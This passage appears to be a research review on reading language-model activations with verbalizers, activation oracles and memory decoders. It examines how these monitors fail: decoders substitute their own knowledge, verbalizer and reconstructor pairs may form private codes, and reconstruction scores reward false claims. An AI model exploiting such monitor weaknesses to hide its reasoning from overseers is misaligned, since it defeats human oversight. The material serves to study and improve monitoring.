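W is a learned matrix, and the weights w(s) are computed as in ordinary attention, with the current activation as the query. At the end of a long file on one client, the summary could in principle draw mostly on the sentence about phone calls. In testing, however, the new vector helped the NLA identify when the author of a passage was writing but made little difference on the other tests.

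Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the verbalizer the activations from twelve consecutive positions directly. The descriptions then began to copy the source text, repeating an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system, so copying is an effective strategy. Much of the reconstruction quality in such a system may come from repeating the words that the target model had just read.

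The *multiscale* version is for long transcripts, where describing every token is impractical. It scales each activation to length one, averages the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens, and describes the average. Three quarters of the training examples are still single positions. With a window of 64, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs about 157 descriptions.

Whether averaging loses information depends on how widely the target model spreads it. A detail present at only one of 64 positions shrinks to a sixty-fourth of its strength in the average, while a detail present at all 64 keeps its full strength and everything else tends to cancel out. The secret words in Taboo were mostly readable at the start of the model's reply, and wider windows made them harder to recover. In another test, Qwen3-8B had a broken tool and made up the information it was supposed to look up. Signs of the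 invention were spread over the whole made-up passage, and descriptions revealed it more often as the window grew, until the window was longer than the passage. For the accounts agent, a wide window would probably be good at picking up the subject of an email but bad at picking up the amount of a refund.

Bazzani and Mossing combined the multilayer input, the attention pooling and a short final phase that rewards true claims, and the result beat the baseline on most of their tests.

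### When longer training makes descriptions less useful

The same tests reveal a problem with training for longer. Averaged over twelve training runs, every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400 steps, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the scores went in different directions:

| What the description should reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| The secret word in Taboo | kept rising for most of training |
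| A concept injected into the target model | kept rising for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | no further gain |
| The age group of a blog's author | no further gain |
| The period in which a book was written | fell |
| A plausible method behind the answer to a maths problem | fell |

Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why useful information might not appear in a description.

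The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain the information needed for the hint and author's age tests, because neither more training nor any of the new designs improved those scores. The hint test requires predicting what the target model would have answered *without* the hint, and that model has no obvious need to work this out while answering. Age may just be hard to infer. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much worse at guessing a blogger's age from the text than at guessing a book's period or a writer's native language.

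Alternatively, the activation may contain the information, but the reward doesn't favour reporting it. Descriptions in these experiments were limited to 150 tokens, so tokens used to mention a book's period couldn't be used for something that might help the reconstructor more, such as the last few words of the text. With enough training, the less valuable information drops out. The paper gives this explanation for the book period and the maths problems, and it fits better than the other two because the target model doesn't change during training. Information that a description revealed at step 100 was still in the activations at step 500, and the verbalizer had already learned to report it. Worse writing might also have contributed, since another language model judged the descriptions, but the tests don't separate the two effects.

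Finally, the verbalizer may not yet have learned to report information that the reward favours. The scores for secret words and injected concepts were still improving late in training, which suggests this. In that case, more training, or better training on the same objective, should help.

These cases call for opposite remedies, which makes an overseer's choice difficult. Suppose the firm trains an NLA on its accounts agent and saves a copy every hundred steps. An early copy's description might include the fact that the client didn't want a phone call, while a later copy's description repeats the end of the sentence in that space and gets a higher FVE as a result. For an injected concept, the later copy would probably be better. The firm can't use FVE to choose between them, and would have to test each copy on examples of the kind of information it wants to find.

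## Whose knowledge a readout expresses

A decoder is itself a language model, so it can answer a test question correctly without revealing anything about the target model. Suppose the accounts agent reads an email about a hotel bill in Zurich, and a decoder given the agent's activations reports that the bill is in Swiss francs. Two different processes could produce this readout. The agent may have worked out the currency and the decoder found it in the activations, or the activations may have encoded only the word "Zurich" and the decoder inferred the currency, as almost any language model could.

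*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* calls information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its replies. A decoder that only repeats the input or adds general knowledge to it provides nothing privileged. An overseer who still has the email could give it to any language model and ask about the currency. The experiments below used activations, except for one near the end, which used memory tokens.

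### Answering from the text alone

The researchers reused a task on which earlier papers had tested both patching and trained decoders. The target model reads a text fragment, such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the decoder has to complete "The official currency of x". Other questions are about the origins of dishes, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and the constellations that stars belong to. An answer counts as correct if it appears within 20 tokens.

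With Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, a decoder trained on LatentQA's data averaged 0.64. An ordinary copy of Llama also averaged 0.64 when the researchers gave it the fragment and the question as plain text, without any activations. With Ministral 8B, reading the text scored 0.68, while decoding the activations scored 0.61. Patching averaged only 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral. Its Llama average rose to 0.49 when the researchers changed only how they scheduled the same computations on their processors.

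A decoder that receives only activations could match the text reader by first recovering the text. To test whether this is possible, the researchers trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the recovered text and the question, but no activations.

| Question | Trained decoder, from activations | Ordinary Llama, from the text | Ordinary Llama, from recovered text |
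|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last two columns are almost identical because the recovery was nearly perfect when it used activations from every position. Text recovered from a single activation usually kept its structure but lost details. For example, the date in "Released in the United States on May 2, 2003" became September 23, 2003, and a team's move to Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium. Even so, answers based on this text were about as good as patching's on half of the tasks.

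A good score on this task is not evidence that the trained decoder does more than recover the input text, though it may. The task can test whether the target model has lost information from its input by a certain layer, but not whether it has added any. The trained decoder's lead on the two questions about athletes may not reflect privileged information, because its training also taught it to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

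### People only the target model knows

To distinguish the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers taught the target model facts that the decoder could not have learned. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They trained the target model on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. In the test, the target model read only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder had to name that person's country or one of their favourites.

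PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the details fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the *shuffled* version, the researchers reassigned the details at random, and Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the *fantasy* version, the names and details are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

On the fantasy version, both patching and the trained decoder scored zero for all six details. The target model had learned the facts reasonably well, correctly completing sentences about these people between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the detail.

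In the shuffled version, the decoder answered from its own knowledge instead of the target model's. The trained decoder had named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, but only 3% in the shuffled one. When the researchers compared the shuffled readouts with the original countries, which the target model had not learned, 94% matched. Given activations from a model that had learned that Mohammad Aziz was from France, the decoder would typically have answered "Pakistan". The decoder must have got the name from the activations, since it had no other source for it, but it supplied the country from its own associations with the name.

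In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the roles, training the decoder on the fantasy biographies and giving it activations from a model that had never seen them. A decoder that reported only the target model's knowledge would have scored zero. The trained decoder answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the detail, and patching the activations into a model with the same knowledge gave correct answers 24% to 50% of the time. Each detail had at most ten possible answers in this version, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but none of the knowledge can have come from the target model.

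The zero scores on the fantasy version are not conclusive. The sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not specifically prompt the target model to recall zephyrball, so the fact may have been in the model's weights but not in its activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers on activations from a larger fantasy dataset, and these were right about 25% of the time. With up to ten possible answers, that suggests the activations contained some of the information but not much. A decoder may also have trouble producing an unfamiliar name like "Veloria" even if the activations encode it.

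The wrong answers on the shuffled version are more troubling than the zeros, because France and Pakistan are equally familiar to the decoder. If the activations contained "France", the decoder overrode it, and if they didn't, the decoder produced an answer with no sign that it was a guess. Either way, an overseer would be misled about what the target model had learned.

### Text inversion and how to test for it

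Activation oracles may be especially likely to rely on text inversion because most of their training examples ask for the words near an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* warns that an oracle can just paraphrase those words when the user asks about something deeper in the model's state.

Suppose the accounts agent writes "The tax rate is 19 per cent. Wait," and is about to correct itself. An oracle reports that the agent is unsure about the tax rate. That may be true, but anyone who could recover the previous sentence would guess the same. The agent may instead have noticed that it was looking at the wrong client's file.

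The researchers ran into this problem when they asked oracles why a reasoning model was about to backtrack. The oracles did better on this task than on tasks where text inversion couldn't help. But when the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to change why it backtracked, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from near the activations. In another test, when a logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information, the oracles couldn't identify what the model was confused about.

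The paper also describes an oracle that answered from its own weights instead of the activations. This spoiled an attempt to find out what Chinese models know about censored topics. An oracle built from such a model learned about the same topics in its original training, and its answers came mostly from that knowledge. If it describes an event that the target model refuses to discuss, the user can't tell whether the description came from the target model's activations.

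The researchers recommend that tests of future oracles routinely include tasks that text inversion can't solve and a run of the same questions without activations. The second check reveals answers that depend only on the question and the oracle's general knowledge, but it would not have caught the mistake about Mohammad Aziz. Without activations, the decoder wouldn't have had his name, so its answer would have changed and the activations would have seemed to matter. Comparing the decoder with a model that reads the source text would have exposed the problem, because that model would probably have guessed Pakistan too.

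*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests a more direct test using inputs that the target model and the decoder would answer differently. If the decoder switches from its own answer to the target model's when given the activations, it is probably reading them. The paper also reports a case in which the question supplied the answer. When asked about the New Zealand coin with the added claim that the currency "must be" the shekel, the trained decoder replied that it was indeed the shekel.

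### Can oracles recover what only the target model learned?

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the invented-people test on their activation oracles. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They used only the shuffled version, which keeps ordinary words like "cricket" but makes guessing from the name useless. The oracles had trained on activations from the original model and had never seen the biographies.

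On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with untrained patching to about 14% with a fully trained oracle. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this gap may exist because Claude absorbed the biographies differently or because they trained its oracle differently. Shuffling doesn't rule out every lucky guess, since an oracle that always answers "football" will be right about a few people. But the improvement over patching suggests that the oracles recovered some facts that were neither in the text nor in their own training.

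The 14% figure is hard to judge because nobody knows how much information the activations contained. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that training may not have encoded the facts robustly. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the target models.

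That last result is good evidence that an oracle can use information from the target model. It is weaker evidence that an overseer needs the oracle, because the overseer can usually get the same facts by asking the target model an open question. Facts available that way are not privileged under the strict definition. The case for an oracle is stronger when the target model refuses to answer, as in the Taboo test, where the secret word was also absent from the text.

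Bauer and colleagues respond to the problem of text inversion by comparing the original oracle with an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text. Both had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change its mind, and the oracle scored higher using activations from the last fifty tokens. But they concede that in many settings an overseer could reach the same insight by reading the model's chain of thought.

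### Knowledge that a model uses but can't report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a target model has but cannot state when asked, which they call latent knowledge. They chose three facts about an author that might help a model predict the next word, but that a chat model probably never learned to report. The tests used

- 901 blog posts, with the author in one of three age groups
- 996 excerpts from books written between 1700 and 1920, divided into three periods
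- 849 English essays by writers with nine different native languages.

They removed documents that revealed the answer. An NLA for Qwen3-8B then described activations from four to eight random positions in each document. Finally, they asked Qwen3-8B itself to judge the author's age group, period or native language, either from the document or from the NLA's descriptions. They tried 32 wordings of the question, because one poorly worded prompt could have made the model seem less capable than it was.

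For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, reading the text was as good as decoding the activations. The Qwen3-8B result also fits the definition of privileged information, because the descriptions contained something the model couldn't report when it answered from the text.

But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than either when it read only the document. The information was in the text, and Qwen3-8B was bad at finding it or putting it into words. An overseer who wants to know where a writer comes from should therefore give the text to the strongest model available. Opus 4.8's answers show only what a reader could infer from the text, so an overseer can't use them to learn what Qwen3-8B has inferred about its user.

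The NLA's descriptions are better evidence on that second question, but they don't settle it. Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may be better than Qwen3-8B at noticing old-fashioned prose or a foreign writer's English. The verbalizer could have learned to remark on such things and then done so for text it recovered from the activations. Qwen3-8B also received eight descriptions for each position, so it may have benefited from many attempts at the same document. It would be fairer to compare the NLA with a copy of Qwen3-8B that was trained to write the same kind of summary from the text and given as many attempts. If the NLA still did better, the most likely reason would be information that the target model had added.

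Bazzani and Mossing point out that their tests suit only models near Qwen3-8B's level. A stronger model can report the tested facts when asked, so researchers would have to find other facts that it uses but can't express. Information that a readout reveals can therefore stop counting as privileged once a better text reader finds it too, even if the activations and decoder haven't changed.

### When nobody has the text

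All of these comparisons depend on someone still having the source text. An agent with latent memory may have discarded it, and in that case text inversion is no longer a confound. A supervisor who wants to know what the client said about the refund needs only a decoder that recovers the note. The near-perfect recovery from Llama's activations would be an excellent result for a memory system, but the researchers had the activation at every token, while a memory keeps only a few vectors.

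The decoder's own knowledge is a more serious problem for memory than for activations. A researcher who has the text can see at once that the Emirates Stadium should be Pizza Hut Park, but without the text, the Emirates Stadium seems a plausible place for a team to move to.

*When Less is More* measured how often general knowledge replaces the contents of a memory. The researchers took passages with altered facts, such as Einstein being born in France, and compressed them into memory tokens. They asked about each altered fact, offering the passage's answer alongside answers plausible in the real world. They compared compressors of different sizes, all with the same eight-billion-parameter decoder.

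| Llama compressor | Compression | Reconstruction score (BLEU) | Correct on altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4:1 | 0.94 | 83% |
| 90 billion parameters | 4:1 | 0.97 | 71% |
| 1 billion parameters | 16:1 | 0.82 | 78% |
| 90 billion parameters | 16:1 | 0.86 | 65% |

The larger compressor produced better reconstructions by the usual measure but more often lost facts that contradicted general knowledge, in one example turning a white strawberry red. The paper calls this "knowledge overwriting" and found that compressors with three or four billion parameters were often the most reliable. Because the decoder was the same throughout, the difference must have arisen when the compressor wrote the memory. A decoder could therefore report the vectors accurately and still return "Germany", which would be a true state claim but a false input claim.

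Suppose the vectors for the refund note keep the client, the approval and the audit, but lose the amount and the word "not". The firm trained its decoder on old correspondence so that it could spell clients' names and recognise the firm's jargon. In that correspondence, this client's refunds were usually 2,400 dollars, and most clients liked a call before an audit. The decoder writes: "The client approved a refund of 2,400 dollars on 3 May and asked us to phone before the audit."

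Training the decoder on the correspondence was reasonable, since a decoder may be unable to produce a name that was missing from its training data, as with Veloria. But it also made the false details more convincing. The supervisor might check the readout against the client's history and find that 2,400 dollars is the usual amount, which is why the decoder produced it. A second decoder trained on the same correspondence would probably produce the same figure for the same reason. A decoder is most likely to replace unusual details, such as a refund of 4,200 dollars or a request *not* to phone, which are the ones a supervisor most needs.

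The supervisor can still adapt Jo's check, which used unrelated activations, by giving the decoder memory tokens from other notes about the same client and asking for the refund amount. If the decoder keeps outputting "2,400 dollars", the amount in the readout probably came from the decoder. Although this check can discredit the readout, it can't recover the 4,200. To make recovery possible, the system would have had to decode the memory when it was first written, compare the result with the note, and keep the note if the two disagreed.

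## Whether a description that rebuilds the vector is true

The training reward for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require its descriptions to be true, even when they rebuild the activation accurately. Reconstruction accuracy is still the figure reported for NLAs, and Dingeto calls it the main criterion that their users apply. The experiments below all used activations, not stored memory tokens.

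### The argument from reconstruction

The case for trusting the score has four premises:

1. The rebuilt activation is close to the original.
2. The reconstructor received only the description, so the information that made the rebuilt activation close came through the text.
3. The text conveyed this information through the ordinary meaning of its words, which a human reader also understands.
4. A false claim would have moved the rebuilt activation away from the original.

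If all four hold, the claims in a description that rebuilds the activation well should be true of it.

Anyone with the original vector can measure how close the rebuilt one is. There is also good evidence that the information comes through the text. Chalnev's reconstructor picked out the right activation from 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, which it couldn't have done without using the descriptions.

Chalnev didn't take this as a sign that the descriptions were good, and some of them had the wrong details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. That description could still lead to the right activation, because few of the other 999 are likely to come from a passage about a girl giving away a number of objects.

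*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) calls this ability identification and contrasts it with discrimination, the ability to tell a true description of an activation from a false one that differs in a detail. An overseer usually knows which activation a description came from and wants to know whether the description is true. Training compares the rebuilt vector with one activation and never compares one description with another, so it doesn't directly reward wording that rules out a false description.

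### Private codes between the two models

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that readers don't know. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "invoice" whenever an activation encoded a refund, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild a refund activation from "invoice", the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by altering descriptions and measuring the change in FVE. FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points, and these drops didn't grow over training. It fell much more when they rewrote the descriptions to be more coherent or summarised them in two or three sentences. But these last two changes also remove information, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

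Denamganaï got a similar result on an open NLA, using a rewriter that had not been trained with the pair. The typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as a description of a different conversation did. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2% as far, so any private convention probably depends more on word order than on word choice. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than a quarter as far, and a reader could not tell which ones they were.

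These tests make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they can't rule out a code based on meaning. For example, a French translation would change "invoice" to "facture", but the reconstructor could still decode that word as a refund.

Dingeto found codes of roughly this kind in small synthetic experiments. The texts came from templates with slots for the details of, say, a story or a market sale, so the correct value of every slot was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. One code used a slot whose value appeared in the text after the activation's position, so the target model hadn't read it yet.

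To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one never trained on the verbalizer's output. Changing a coded statement damaged the reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% of the time with the new one. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

The toy results don't show that larger NLAs have such codes. In the closest test on released NLAs, which Denamganaï summarises, Anurin gave descriptions from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but the loss was equal to about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This loss could come from private codes or just from differences between the two target models.

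### Changing one claim

The premise that a false claim would hurt the reconstruction is the weakest of the four. Denamganaï tested it on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using an activation near the end of each of 40 real chatbot conversations. For each conversation, another model wrote up to eight altered versions of the NLA's description, each changing one claim and keeping 96% to 98% of the words. A version counted only if its new content was absent from the conversation and a language model judged that its meaning had changed.

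The reconstructor served as a stand-in for a human reader. It turned each account *c* into a vector R(c), and the account with the higher score won:

score(c) = cos(R(c), h),

where h is the original activation. This is a generous test, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

| Competing account | Comparisons won by the NLA's own description |
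|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 320 of 320 |
| Same description with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9%, depending on the method |

The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance. Falsifying two or four claims made little difference. The reconstructor could still use the rivals, which identified the right activation among all 40 in 94.9% of cases, almost the same as the originals (95.0%).

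In one case, the NLA's description contained nine claims, including that the user's field was trademark compliance. The rival description had "copyright" in place of "trademark" and the same other eight claims. A supervisor who relied on the rival description would look up the wrong body of law.

The reconstructor barely notices such a change because it is smooth, which means that small changes to its input cause small changes to its output. On average, changing one token moved the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees. The reconstructor was already about 22 degrees away from the original, and the movement was almost at right angles to that error. (In a space with 3,584 dimensions, a small step in no particular direction is nearly always at right angles to a given line.) The new error is therefore roughly the long side of a right-angled triangle:

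√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees.

That is an increase of 0.06 degrees, which matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rival descriptions with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much, and a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A false description in nearly the same words therefore scores better than a true one in different words.

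Denamganaï also offers an unproved general bound. Suppose that changing a share *w* of the words moves the rebuilt activation by at most L × w, and that noise of size σ affects each comparison. Then

share of comparisons won ≤ 1/2 + C·L·w / (σ√(2π)),

where C is a constant that depends on the geometry. For rivals that change about 2% of the words, the limit is close to one half unless the reconstructor is very sensitive compared with the noise.

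The experiment is small, with one NLA and one random seed, and over a third of the slots for one-claim rivals were unfilled. It also tests only claims about the input, such as whether the conversation was about trademarks, which anyone with the transcript could check. Denamganaï hasn't yet measured how well such a reader would do. The reconstructor might be better or worse at detecting false claims about what the model is planning.

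The result could also look worse than it should because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's own description is true without checking each claim. If the original claim was already false, the test compared two false accounts, and there was no reason to expect a better reconstruction from either. This may have happened often, because most claims were false in the similar NLA described below.

### Deleting and flipping claims

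The best evidence that truth affects the score comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted claims one at a time from descriptions by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text damaged it more than removing an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

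Šekrst and Geld argue that even this result reflects how close the claims are to the text's subject, not whether they are true. The reconstructor can still use a false claim about a Korean king to infer that the text concerns Korean history, so deleting the claim removes useful information. True claims about a text also tend to be closest to its subject. If the score measured truth, they argue, false claims should lower it equally whether or not they are related to the text.

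A deletion test can't separate these explanations, because it removes the subject along with the claim. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" keeps the subject nearly the same. The rival descriptions in that experiment lost somewhat more often than descriptions with a mechanical word swap, so truth itself may have a weak effect. Denamganaï had instead predicted that fluent false claims would be harder to reject.

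Dingeto ran a larger test on a released Qwen NLA, replacing 1,517 specific claims one at a time with false alternatives. A claim counted as grounded if

score(original description) − score(description with the claim changed) > τ,

where the score is 0 for a chance match and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average. With τ at 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims were grounded, and with τ at 0.02, only 4.2%. The method misses a lot: in a control, it detected a topic that the activation did encode only 28% of the time. But even if the real share were four times higher, over 80% of the specific claims would have no measurable support from the score. Paraphrasing left the score largely intact, while masking the content words made it collapse, so the score depends mainly on the general subject.

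### A false start with good reconstruction

Zhang and Turner (2026) give the clearest counterexample in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from ordinary summaries and another from deliberately false ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were true of the text, giving partial credit.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
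|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries almost caught up on reconstruction without becoming much more truthful. In the ordinary NLA, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction while the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds. Training quickly removed the remarks about Carthage, which didn't help reconstruction. False claims that varied with the text remained, perhaps because the reconstructor could use them.

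Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction, so the rest of a description can be wrong without lowering the FVE much. Claude almost always quoted the last word of a text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. In describing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, it moved the craft's origins to Portuguese fishing villages but correctly gave the final word as "wheat". An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

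The other explanation is that the false claims contain information. Claude probably invents different falsehoods for a recipe than for a legal notice, and a reconstructor could learn which falsehoods go with which kind of text. This would be a code based on meaning, so it would probably still work if the claims were translated into French.

The experiment used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the percentages may not carry over to larger NLAs.

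### Identifying an activation without saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld raise an objection that would apply even if every claim about the input were true. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words might be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not affect the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector. They conclude that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to find the activation, not whether it is right about what the activation does.

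They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The model's answer could have shown that the researchers were wrong about the feature's role.

One reply is that editing an NLA's description can also change what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written poem, rebuilt a vector from each version, and used the difference between the two vectors to alter the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word had an effect, but point out that the evidence came from watching the model's behaviour. A different word that produced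 the same vector would have scored equally well on reconstruction, even if it described the vector wrongly.

This reply is convincing, and the reconstructor also makes such interventions easy to set up. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the part of a description about what the activation does, then rebuilding the vector from both the original and the edited version. If the two vectors match, the score is no evidence for that part. If they differ, the researcher can apply the difference to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They also propose reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its function, and requiring more checking when a mistake would do more harm.

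Suppose a description of the accounts agent's activation reads "client asked for no calls before the audit; agent intends to comply". The firm could change "comply" to "ignore the request", apply the resulting change to the activation in a simulation, and see whether the agent phones the client before the audit. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the intention might still be real but stored at another layer or position, so the firm should treat that part of the description as unverified.

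### Training against rival accounts

Denamganaï proposes adding a term to NLA training that rewards true accounts for scoring above false rivals. A typical loss for this kind of comparison is

loss = max(0, γ − score(true account) + score(best rival)),

which reaches zero only when the true account leads by a margin of γ. If the rebuilt vectors are 22 and 22.06 degrees from the original, the scores are 0.9272 and 0.9268. With γ at 0.01, the loss is 0.0096, or nearly the whole margin, so training would have plenty to correct.

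Nobody has reported trying this yet. Someone could use the source text to write both true and false accounts of the input, but testing claims about a model's plans would first require knowing those plans. In a related attempt, Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but individual claims did no better on a separate check. The verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised its score.

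The existing reconstructor's output might also contain more information than the score uses. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on this output, and it distinguished original descriptions from altered ones with an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the usual score. But by the paper's definitions, the alterations changed the wording and kept the meaning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the verbalizer's style. Denamganaï hasn't yet tested it on the false rivals.

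### Training the target model to be readable

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto changes the target model instead. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that read the activations at one layer and predict facts that the designer has chosen, such as which of 64 words appeared recently in the text. The target model and the classifiers train together on

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss,

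where *w* sets how much the classifiers matter. The target model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. Dingeto then tests this with newly trained classifiers, called probes, in case the original ones and the model have adapted to each other.

In the synthetic experiments, new NLAs trained on the altered models described the chosen facts correctly almost 100% of the time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where fewer than half (44%) of the words the NLA reported were in the text, compared with 6% for an NLA on an ordinary version of the model.

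The probes were more reliable than the descriptions. On Pythia, a probe ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model's probe. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaced true words in a description with the false ones that damaged the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for false words. The probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.952, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance.

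Making the model more readable raises its language-modelling loss, measured in nats. Keeping 64 words readable on Pythia raised the loss by 0.010 nats, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of that size means the model gives each correct next token about 1% less probability on average. For 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or about 13% to 18% less probability. The gain in readability fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in use.

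RECAP can't be added to a finished model without further training, and it protects only the facts the designer chose. For other words, the probe on the altered model did no better than the one on the ordinary model (an AUC of 0.66 against 0.70). RECAP also shows only what an activation contains, not what the model uses. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

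The accounting firm could use this method to make "the client doesn't want a phone call" readable in its agent's activations. A probe would then be a better way to check for that fact than a description. The description would still be useful for suggesting things the firm hadn't thought to include, but RECAP doesn't guarantee that those suggestions are true.

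## False details and how confident a readout should be

A probe can check a readout only for facts chosen in advance. A supervisor has to judge everything else from the readout itself, so it helps to know which statements tend to be false and whether a decoder can signal its uncertainty. The experiments below tested readouts of activations, not of stored memory tokens.

A readout of the refund note could let the supervisor down in several ways:

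- "The client approved a refund of 6,150 dollars" is a confabulation, a fluent, specific and false statement.
- "A financial matter involving a client" is vague. It is true, but it would be true of nearly every note the firm has.
- "The client approved a refund of 4,200 dollars on 3 May" is accurate and specific, but it omits the request not to phone.
- "Refund of 4,200 dollars approved 3/5" is ambiguous, because an American reader would take the date as 5 March.

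The supervisor can see that a readout is vague and ask again, but can't see a confabulation or an omission in the same way. A decoder can also avoid false details by leaving details out, since a readout that never mentions an amount can't get it wrong. A low rate of false claims is therefore a good sign only if the readouts still contain specifics.

### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims that could be checked against the source text, then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. For a text about Korean historical records, a claim about the theme might be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, a claim about an entity that it names a figure called Jungjong, and a claim about a detail that it contains a certain quotation.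 Zhang and Turner report that the source texts supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. Haiku sometimes miscategorised claims, but the gap is too large for those errors to explain.

A guess at a theme is more likely to be right than a guess at a detail, because "a payment to a client" fits hundreds of the firm's notes, while "4,200 dollars" may fit only one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also found that a single false claim barely changes the rebuilt vector, so the reconstructor does little to discourage false details. The warm start may also teach the verbalizer to quote too freely. The instructions for Claude's summaries invited it to include examples from the text, and the verbalizer learned the same style without having the text, so it may produce a quotation even when the activation doesn't encode one.

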